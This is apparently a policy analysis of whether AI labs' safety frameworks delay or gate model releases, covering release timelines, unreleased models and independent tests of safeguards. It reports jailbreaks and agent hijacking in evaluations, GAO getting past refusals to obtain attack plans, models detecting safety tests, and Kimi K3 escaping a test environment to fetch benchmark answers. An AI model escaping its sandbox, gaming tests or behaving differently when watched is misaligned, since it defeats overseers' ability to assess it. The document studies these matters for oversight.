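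| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, simulated network attack | Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |

So the right match for DeepSeek V4 could be a US model released two, five or eight months earlier. UK AISI treats its network simulations as weaker evidence than its short tasks, because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or long-term planning ability. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

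General measures tend to give shorter lags than cyber tests. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind on its general index since January 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3 95 days behind, counting from the release of the first public proprietary model with the same general score to the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. Zvi Mowshowitz guessed six months in *On Kimi K3* and thought that benchmarks overstated the model's capability. The cyber lags are the relevant ones for a study of cyber gating.

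Matching by level has a different weakness, because conditions change between the two launches. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, few models could get halfway through the simulated attack. By the time Moonshot released Kimi K3, four publicly released closed models had completed it. Moonshot could argue that K3 added little to what attackers already had, while Anthropic had less experience to draw on. The law may also differ. GPT-5 came out before California enacted SB 53, and DeepSeek V4 came out after it took effect.

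Both methods are likely to exaggerate the effect of frameworks on caution. Matching by date compares the ungated model with a more dangerous one, while matching by capability level compares it with one that was newer and less well understood when it launched. Safeguards are an exception, because a later developer can copy methods that did not exist when the earlier model came out, which would make the ungated release look better.

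Using the smaller models of leading developers is a good way to reduce both errors. CAISI needed a US model of similar ability to compare with DeepSeek V4 on cost, and chose GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 on CAISI's scale, give or take 46, against 800 for DeepSeek V4. The two models also match on cyber ability and release date. Both solved 32% of the cyber tasks, although CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's figure from a subset, and they came out within about six weeks of each other.

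The drawback is that a developer may release a small model on terms it set for a larger one. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI classifies Sol, Terra and Luna as High in both cybersecurity and biology, though it says it adapted the safeguards to each model. If Luna launches when Sol is ready, Luna's launch date reflects the tests on Sol.

GPT-5.4 mini is also closed, whereas anyone can download DeepSeek V4. OpenAI's gpt-oss allows a comparison between two open-weight models. CAISI's *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released three months later. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% to gpt-oss's 42.2% on one cyber benchmark, and 40.0% to 49.5% on the other. Of the pairs considered here, this is the best for studying whether a framework changes how a developer prepares an open-weight release, though both models are weak by 2026 standards.

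### The launches of July 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3 reached the public within about a week and look suitable for comparison. Artificial Analysis scored them at 59, 54 and 57, close enough to suggest similar general ability. OpenAI has a framework and states its risk decisions. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, inherited a framework but did not publish a transparency report alongside Grok 4.5. Moonshot has no framework.

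However, the three are poorly matched. Kimi K3 is far behind the leading US models in cyber ability. Grok 4.5's cyber ability is hard to judge, because SpaceXAI promoted it for coding and office work and compared it with rivals on engineering, speed and price. Musk called it "an Opus-class model", as Axios reported in *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5*, but Opus models differ widely in cyber ability. Grok 4.5 needs its own result on a test such as ExploitBench before anyone uses it to study cyber gating.

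The US government also intervened in one of the launches. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* says OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners because the government asked it to, so that officials could assess the model. In its announcement, OpenAI instead said it phased the release because it considered GPT-5.6 Sol a large step up in ability and was unsure that benchmarks could capture every way of using it, although the model had not crossed the Critical threshold. Both accounts may be true, so the restriction can't be credited entirely to OpenAI's framework. The government had made a similar request to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

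The set is more useful when split into pairs. Grok 4.5 is closer to GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 55, than to Sol. Grok 4.5 and Terra are both closed models from American companies and launched a day apart, so country, law and date are nearly the same. If a cyber test confirmed that their abilities were similar, they would be the strongest pair of the month, and the government's request would be the main remaining complication. For a study of cyber gating, Kimi K3 should be paired with Opus 4.6. With only one pair of each kind, a difference could easily come from a quirk of one company, so the July launches are better for generating hypotheses than for estimating an effect.

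### Models that developers never release

All of these pairs leave out models that never launched. If frameworks work mainly by stopping releases, a sample of releases omits their main effect. Suppose two companies train ten models each, and every model has an equally capable counterpart at the other company. The first company has no framework and launches all ten. The second has a framework that blocks its two most dangerous models, and it launches the other eight exactly as the first company does. Someone matching releases by capability would find eight pairs with no differences and discard the first company's two most dangerous models because they have no match. The measured effect would be zero, although the framework stopped two of the second company's ten releases.

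There is good reason to think such models exist. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who told the news outlet Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to launch. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

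This is strong evidence that the sample is incomplete, but weaker evidence that frameworks are the reason. The sources are anonymous, and they describe a general fear about control rather than a test result that crossed a written threshold. At a company without a framework, employees might have the same fear about the same model, and executives might also hold the model back.

Developers also keep models internal for reasons other than danger. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its strongest model at the time. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so it was useful without being released.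 But Anthropic also said it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements in ability. Outsiders can't tell how much this uncertainty affected the decision not to release it.

Cost can also delay a release. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April, it said the model was very expensive to run and that it wanted to make the model more efficient before any general release. A developer may also wait because a better version is nearly ready or because a government has asked it to.

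Some models missing from a sample are released later. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. A sample that ended on 31 August would have left Astra out, but by mid-November Artificial Analysis was ranking a public model named GPT-6.2 Astra. A comparison should therefore state the date its sample ends and list the models that developers had announced but not released by then.

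Holding models back also distorts the matching. Raschka and Epoch AI measure how far open-weight models trail the best publicly released closed models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a framework delays a US launch by two months, the measured lag of an open-weight rival can shrink by up to two months even if the rival has not improved. Dating the US model from the end of its training would avoid this, but developers rarely publish that date.

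The practical remedy is to also list every model that a developer is known to have held back, with the stated reason and any later launch date. The analyst can then calculate the result twice, assuming first that the framework stopped none of these models and then that it stopped all of them. If a company released 18 models near a threshold and held back two, its framework stopped between none and 10% of the 20. The true range may be wider, because outsiders don't know about every unreleased model. Companies with frameworks are also more likely to disclose unreleased models, as Anthropic did with Model 2 in a risk report. If Moonshot or DeepSeek shelved a model, the public might never hear of it, and frameworks would appear to stop more releases than they do.

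## Comparing how long releases take

After pairing releases by capability, an analyst can count the days each one took. The result depends on the starting point, and outsiders can see only some of the possible starting points.

### Four release clocks

The most direct measure is the time from a model's final checkpoint to its release. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and the final one is the finished version that the developer releases. Only the developer and any outside testers who received that version can say when it was finished.

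How long a release takes can also be measured from the model's first internal use. Employees know when they got the model, but developers rarely publish the date. For example, OpenAI says that during internal testing of GPT-5.6, its researchers generated more than twice as much text per day as they ever had with GPT-5.5, but it does not say when that testing began.

Anyone can measure the time from announcement to general access and the documentation lag. The table shows these two measures, or the nearest available version of them, for releases from 2025 and 2026, counting the starting date as day 0.

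| Release | Framework | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | Limited preview, 26 June 2026 | General release, 9 July 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Warning about cyber ability, 7 August 2026 | First release, 3 September 2026 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | First release, 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT Plus subscribers, 4 September 2026 | 1 |
| gpt-oss | Yes | Postponement, 11 July 2025 | Release, 5 August 2025 | 25 |
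| Kimi K3 | No | Launch, 16 July 2026 | Planned release of weights, 27 July 2026 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | Limited preview, 26 June 2026 | System card, 26 June 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | First release, 3 September 2026 | System card, 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Public preview, 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | Release, 2025 | No safety report | None |
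| Kimi K2 Thinking | No | Release, 6 November 2025 | CAISI's test results, 12 December 2025 | 36 |

Differences of a day are not meaningful here, because sources date the same event differently. For example, Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* gives 17 July as the launch date of Kimi K3.

"General access" is also hard to date. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but only a limited set of organisations could use it that day, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Plus subscribers got it a day later, but Notebookcheck found that they could use it only in OpenAI's coding and work tools and needed the more expensive Pro plan to use it in ordinary chat. The interval also depends on the starting date. Astra took 28 days to reach Plus subscribers counting from OpenAI's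 August warning, three days from 1 September, when OpenAI said the model was coming soon, and one day from the first release. An analyst should choose the starting and ending events before computing any intervals, and use the same two for every release.

### Late and missing safety reports

Promptfoo (2025), a company that tests the security of AI models, dates the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days later. Google DeepMind's current index, *Model cards*, gives the date of the latest update, 27 June, and using that date would make the gap 94 days.

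Despite the lag, Google may have tested on time. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had completed its evaluations before the release. If so, Google could have based its launch decision on results it had not yet published. But the card was only six pages long, and Google wrote in it that a report on dangerous capabilities was still "coming soon". In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". For at least three weeks, the public could not check whether the results justified the launch.

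Google and its critics also disagreed about when to start measuring the documentation lag. Google treated the March version as a preview and planned a full technical report for after the general release. It published a longer report in late June. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter that August asking Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. They also asked it to publish exact testing timelines, which would be far better evidence about gating than the documentation lag is.

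OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. This is a fair reason to expect little danger, and a release far from any threshold is weak evidence about gating. But dropping GPT-4.1 from the data would make OpenAI look more punctual than it was. The lower half of the table lists four releases by developers with a framework. Three had reports, with lags of 0, 0 and 22 days, and the fourth never got one. The average lag is about seven days, but that leaves out the release with no report. A better measure is the share of releases with a report by a fixed date, which is two of the four on the day of release and three of the four within 30 days.

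The 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking are not comparable with these lags, because CAISI, not Moonshot, published the results, and it tested a model that was already public. The results could not have influenced the launch, and they are not evidence of what Moonshot tested beforehand.

Since January 2026, a large developer that doesn't publish a report may also be violating California's SB 53. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken that law with Grok 4.5.

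A report published on time can still change later. OpenAI added results from a new set of tests to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 3 August, 25 days after the general release. An analyst who reads only the current version might assume that OpenAI had those results when it decided to launch.

### The 13 days before GPT-5.6's general release

OpenAI accepted the US government's request for a limited preview but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). General access began on 9 July after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

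The 13 days between the preview and the general release therefore mostly reflect how long the government's assessment took. OpenAI had already spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in its safeguards and had judged them sufficient in the system card released with the preview. If OpenAI's framework delayed GPT-5.6, it probably did so during those weeks, whose dates OpenAI did not publish.

OpenAI used the preview to keep testing. UK AISI reported that within hours of starting its cyber tests, it found universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for many different requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with them before the public release. If UK AISI found them during the preview, OpenAI might have needed some of the 13 days even without the government's request.

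Comparing GPT-5.6 with Astra by the time since their first users got access is misleading. GPT-5.6 took 13 days to reach general release, while the more dangerous Astra reached Plus subscribers in one day. This is because OpenAI delayed Astra before its first release, whereas the government's request delayed GPT-5.6 after its preview had begun.

### Two open-weight models in July 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Moonshot were each about to release an open-weight model. Neither company could withdraw its model after launch, so comparing the two holds constant one major reason for caution. OpenAI's Aidan Clark wrote of his company's model, "This one can't be deprecated" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

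OpenAI had planned to launch its gpt-oss model in the week of 14 July. On Friday 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Moonshot released Kimi K2 the same day, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI launched gpt-oss on 5 August (Fortune, 2025), 18 to 22 days later than planned, depending on the intended weekday. The simplest interpretation is that safety testing delayed OpenAI's release by about three weeks, while Moonshot, which had no framework, went ahead with its own.

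But OpenAI may also have delayed because it feared that its model would look weak beside Kimi K2. Some online commentators thought so, though Gizmodo found no confirmation from the company. The timing is slight evidence against this explanation for the postponement, because OpenAI would have had only hours to assess Kimi K2 unless it knew about the model in advance. Competition is a better explanation for the length of the delay. On 30 July the software developer Willison (2025) wondered whether OpenAI wanted gpt-oss to be notably better than a series of new Chinese open-weight models, including some from Alibaba and Z.ai.

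The delay may have had other causes. Gizmodo also quoted a rumour that OpenAI had found a serious problem shortly before the release, which might or might not have concerned safety. OpenAI had also postponed the same model once before. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* recounts that Altman explained the earlier delay by citing something "unexpected and quite amazing" and didn't mention safety. The model was therefore prone to delays unrelated to dangerous-capability tests.

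Knowing whether OpenAI changed the weights after 11 July would help to choose between these explanations. If it left them unchanged, it could hardly have been using the time to catch up with Kimi K2. But if it changed them, the evidence would be ambiguous, because improving a model's abilities and training it to refuse dangerous requests both change the weights.

Another weakness of this pair is that we know about gpt-oss's delay only because Altman had announced a launch week. Moonshot could have postponed Kimi K2 by a month without anyone outside the company noticing. Comparing announced delays will therefore make developers who share their plans look slower than those who don't.

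### Reports that OpenAI cut its testing time

Press reports sometimes reveal details of release timelines that outsiders cannot otherwise see. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called the change "reckless".

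Windows Central adds two details that make the report more worrying. Testers of GPT-4 discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, so a test of a few days could miss similar ones. OpenAI also planned a launch party for GPT-4o before the safety tests. This is some evidence that the tests were meant to ratify a launch already decided on, though OpenAI could still have cancelled the party.

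OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Another complaint was that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints instead of the final model, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI said those checkpoints were nearly identical to the versions it released. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the shortened testing, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

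The reports are credible evidence that OpenAI's tests became shorter, but weaker evidence that OpenAI stopped making releases depend on test results. GPT-4's six months of testing came before OpenAI had a safety framework, and the tests that lasted days came after it adopted one. Testing of any length, from two days to six months, can stop a release only if someone is willing to cancel the launch. There are also no similar accounts of testing at Moonshot or DeepSeek, so the reports cannot show whether OpenAI spent more or less time on testing than a developer without a framework would have.

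### Why the length of a delay can mislead

A developer usually has to finish several things before it can launch a model, and the slowest one sets the date:

launch day = the latest of (tests finished, product ready, computing capacity ready, any government request met)

A developer can make a release conditional on test results without delaying it. Suppose the product is ready on day 30, there is enough computing capacity on day 35, and the tests finish on day 20. The launch takes place on day 35, so testing adds no delay, although a bad result would have stopped the launch. If the tests finish on day 50 instead, they delay the launch by 15 days.

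By the same rule, a delay is weak evidence of gating. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. If a company with a safety framework had done this, outsiders might easily have suspected a safety problem. Governments can also interrupt a release at any stage. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its launch because of a US directive.

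A short interval between finishing a model and launching it is equally weak evidence against gating, because developers can do much of their testing during training, on earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. By the time such a model is finished, the framework may already have caused most of the delay.

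Automated testing also weakens the link between effort and calendar time. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to run automated attacks against GPT-5.6 and its safeguards. That work would take a single A100 80 years, but 10,000 of them could finish it in about three days. A test of a few days in 2026 could therefore be more extensive than a test of several months in 2023, at least for attacks that a computer can carry out, though it would not replace a human expert who needs two months to discover a new danger.

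### Delays that grow near a threshold

Releases are delayed for many reasons, so the most informative pattern is a delay that grows only when a model nears a capability threshold. Even then, a more capable model may take longer to release because it needs more computing capacity or more work on the product. Developers without a framework show how much of the slowdown would have happened anyway.

Suppose a developer with a framework usually takes 10 days to release a finished model, but takes 30 days when the model is near a threshold. A developer without one takes 8 days for ordinary models and 13 for similarly dangerous ones. The first slows down by 20 days and the second by 5, so the estimated effect of the framework is 15 days. This calculation removes any constant difference between the companies, such as slower lawyers or a longer marketing campaign. It does not remove causes of delay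 that affect only one company's most capable models. For example, US officials have made requests to American developers about models with strong cyber abilities, which are also the models most likely to be near a threshold.

Astra comes closest to the predicted pattern. OpenAI said in a statement on 1 September that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. It announced no such delay for GPT-5.6, which stayed below the Critical threshold. The government does not seem to have asked for the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans.

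The Hugging Face incident makes it hard to say how much of the delay came from the framework. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that Astra was some weeks late because everything had paused after the incident and the company had then taken extra time on safety (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told Fortune (2026) that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both statements can be true, but neither shows how much of the delay came from the pause and how much from the extra safety work. The 27 days in the table don't measure the delay either, because OpenAI had announced no launch date.

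The calculation also needs an ungated release near Critical, and none exists. Kimi K3 might serve as the ungated release at High, but the analyst would need the date of each model's final checkpoint or a good substitute. Until developers publish those dates, the best additional evidence would be another Critical model whose launch slowed down without a security incident in the same weeks.

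## Comparing the safeguards on released models

Only a developer knows when it finished a model, but anyone with access to the released version can test its safeguards. Outsiders can therefore compare safeguards more directly than the time developers take to release a finished model. The main risk is mixing up three things: the safeguards a developer reports, the safeguards running in the product, and how well they hold when an independent tester tries to get past them.

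### Reported, running and tested safeguards

Counting the safeguards in system cards mostly measures what developers disclose. A developer without a framework may train its model to refuse dangerous requests without publishing anything about it. Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it released in June 2026, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most malicious cyber requests.

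A reported safeguard may also be missing from part of the product, such as the interface that programmers use. Users' experiences sometimes provide evidence that a safeguard is running. Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. This suggests that a safeguard against biological misuse was working, but it doesn't show how much effort a determined attacker would need to get past it.

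A list of safeguards can also stay the same while their strength changes. According to the Center for AI Safety, UK AISI found general bypasses of GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards within hours. OpenAI says it then repaired the safeguards before the public release. A list of them might look the same before and after the repair.

A comparison between developers is fair only if one independent tester sends every model the same requests, tries equally hard to get past each model's safeguards, and grades the answers the same way. Few such tests exist, and CAISI ran two of the most useful.

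### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5% to 12% for the US models, so none of them seems to have done much worse than the average.

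The gap of 86 percentage points may not be due to frameworks, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had them and DeepSeek did not. The requests included ordinary misuse, such as phishing and malware, whereas the dangerous abilities that the two American companies could not rule out that year were biological. None of OpenAI's models had yet reached the High level in cybersecurity, so its framework did not require the company to make them refuse requests for phishing or malware. OpenAI probably trained them to refuse for more ordinary reasons, such as its reputation.

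The same evaluation covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Safety frameworks do not usually cover hijacking, so having one should have little effect on it. That makes hijacking what medical researchers call a negative control, an outcome the treatment shouldn't affect. If two groups differ on it, they probably differ in other ways too. The hijacking gap suggests that the US companies had done more security work in general, which could also explain much of the gap in refusals.

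CAISI's 2026 assessment compared GLM-5.2 with three Claude Opus models, GPT-5.5 and two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| Exploit development | 10 ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 messages each | Refused none |
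| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, with and without public jailbreaks | Answered much more often than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models |
| Agent hijacking | The best of 31 public attacks in each scenario | No public attack succeeded |

Neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai had a safety framework, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 mostly refused the kind of request that DeepSeek's models had answered in 2025. The two evaluations used different requests, so their figures are not directly comparable, but GLM-5.2 shows that a developer can train a model to refuse overtly malicious requests without having a framework.

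The gap was still wide in biology, where American developers had strengthened their safeguards under their frameworks. We would expect this pattern if gating matters, but it could also arise because Chinese regulation does not explicitly require such safeguards. CAISI graded how often and in how much detail each model answered, but not whether the answers were correct, so the gap may overstate the difference in real danger.

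The exploit result is harder to interpret. Security researchers also write exploits, so these requests are not clearly harmful. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when the request is not overtly malicious.

The samples are also small. If a model refuses all 30 requests in a test, it could still answer up to about 10% of similar requests, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it refuses none of ten tasks, it could still refuse up to about a quarter of similar ones. These tests can detect a gap as large as 8% versus 94%, but not a gap of a few percentage points between two careful developers.

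Developers without a framework also differ among themselves. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research, a Singapore-based laboratory, found that a jailbreak that had been public for three years worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Frameworks would therefore look more effective in a comparison with DeepSeek alone than in one with Alibaba alone.

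Neo Research also measured how often models recognised a test and adjusted their behaviour. The rate was 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 60% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. If models refuse more often when they recognise a test, independent results could overstate Anthropic's safeguards more than DeepSeek's. But Neo Research used fictional scenarios that threatened a model's goals or continued operation, and the rates may be different for requests about weapons.

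### Bypasses of framework holders' safeguards

Having a framework does not make a company's safeguards hard to get past. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, all from companies with a framework. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (October 2026) reports that every platform produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two did so for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. Each time, GAO triggered safeguards (refusals, deleted information or suspended accounts) and got past them with common techniques. It checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

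This is strong evidence that the safeguards were running and that they were not enough. But GAO tested no developer without a framework, so we can't tell from its results whether frameworks improve safeguards. It also randomly assigned each platform a letter and a scenario and did not reveal which was which, so outsiders can't use the report to compare xAI, which states no risk decisions, with the other three. Conventional bombs and physical attacks on power lines are not among the most common threats in safety frameworks, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still do badly on this test.

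UK AISI's "within hours" and GAO's "less than 12 hours" measure different things. UK AISI looked for bypasses that worked across many cyber requests, while GAO wanted one usable plan per platform. The effort needed to bypass a safeguard would be a good measure of its strength only if the same testers, with the same goal, also tested models from developers without a framework.

### Why the target matters more than the strength

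A safeguard's strength depends on many things besides a framework, including money, skilled staff and experience with earlier attacks, so a rich company may have stronger safeguards against every hazard. A gate should have a narrower effect. If a test flags a risk in biology, we would expect the developer to add protection there, but not necessarily against fraud.

This makes it possible to subtract a company's general level of care:

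estimated effect = gap in the flagged hazard − gap in other hazards

Suppose a developer with a framework answers 5% of dangerous biology requests and 20% of requests for help with fraud, while a developer without one answers 60% and 35%. The gap is 55 percentage points in biology and 15 in fraud, so the estimated effect of the framework is the difference, 40 points. The method does not correct for other causes that apply only to biology, such as government pressure on biological risks. It also works poorly when both developers refuse almost all fraud requests, because the gap in fraud is then close to zero even if one developer is more careful.

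Claude Opus 4 is a good example of such targeting. When Anthropic released it in May 2025, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applied a stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3, which included filters that check conversations for help with such weapons. Anthropic launched a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lower Level 2. The extra protection was therefore specific to the flagged hazard and model, while the company, country and date were the same for both launches.

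So general caution is a poor explanation for the difference. But filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate users, so a company without a framework might also have reserved them for its most capable model. The comparison is good evidence that a test result determined which model got the filters, though it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would have built none without its policy.

OpenAI rated GPT-5 as High for biology but not for cybersecurity. According to the cybersecurity news outlet CyberScoop, OpenAI worked with UK AISI between May and August 2025 to test and improve the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. The work focused on biological misuse and began well before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, test models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its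 monitoring models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a reasonable match for GPT-5 in general ability. In CAISI's 2026 assessment, V4 answered sensitive biology questions even more often than GLM-5.2. V4, which had no gate, is thus less protected than GPT-5 in biology, the hazard that OpenAI had flagged. The size of the gap is unknown because the US group in CAISI's assessment did not include GPT-5.

A safeguard can target the right hazard and still fail. The Next Web reported that researchers at Cisco, a network equipment company, got past the biological safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. An analyst who looked only at how hard the safeguards were to bypass might conclude that the frameworks had done nothing, even if the developers had built these safeguards because of their own test results.

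### Kimi K3.1 Pro, a targeted safeguard without a framework

Moonshot AI had no known safety framework when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, but it added a safeguard against the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows initial training. During this work, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting such flaws. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) recounts that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed security-related data from both but kept general coding tasks.

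Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. An unfiltered version, trained without the cuts, solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Outsiders rarely get such a direct comparison between a released model and what the developer could have released instead. They can test the released weights themselves, but they have to rely on Moonshot for the unfiltered version's results.

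Removing the data lowered the share of tasks K3.1 Pro solved from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so the removal also put K3.1 Pro behind a rival it would otherwise have beaten.

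That order is consistent with the principle Moonshot stated. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company aims not to publish weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This principle resembles a capability threshold that rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. It sets no fixed level of hacking ability that would be too dangerous to release regardless of what competitors have released.

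Moonshot measured a dangerous ability in its model and changed the model before releasing it. This is close to evaluation gating, but Moonshot had no published policy that required it. A targeted safeguard is therefore better evidence that testing influenced a release than that a safety framework did.

Moonshot may also have been responding to outside pressure. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI-driven technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. Removing training data takes planning, so the draft was probably published too late to explain the decision, though Moonshot might have known about the proposal earlier. Kimi K3 had also drawn scrutiny in August, after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

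Moonshot does not appear to have published a framework since then. DeepSeek has, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Its policy sets conditions for future releases, including restrictions on publishing weights. DeepSeek V4 is still coded "no policy" because the company released it months before the policy, but DeepSeek's future models will not belong in the comparison group.

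### How downloadable weights change the measurement

Many safeguards are part of a service, not the model, so they don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer.

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training | Limits what the model can do | Still limits it, though someone could try to retrain the missing ability |
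| Trained refusals | Apply to every user | Remain until a user removes or bypasses them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Apply wherever the developer runs them | Absent unless the user adds them |
| Account checks and monitoring | Let the developer block users | Absent |
| Later repairs | Reach every user | Reach only those who install a new version |

OpenAI could repair GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards for everyone after UK AISI found bypasses, and Anthropic can route some requests for Fable 5 to a weaker model. Moonshot can't do either for copies of K3.1 Pro that people run themselves.

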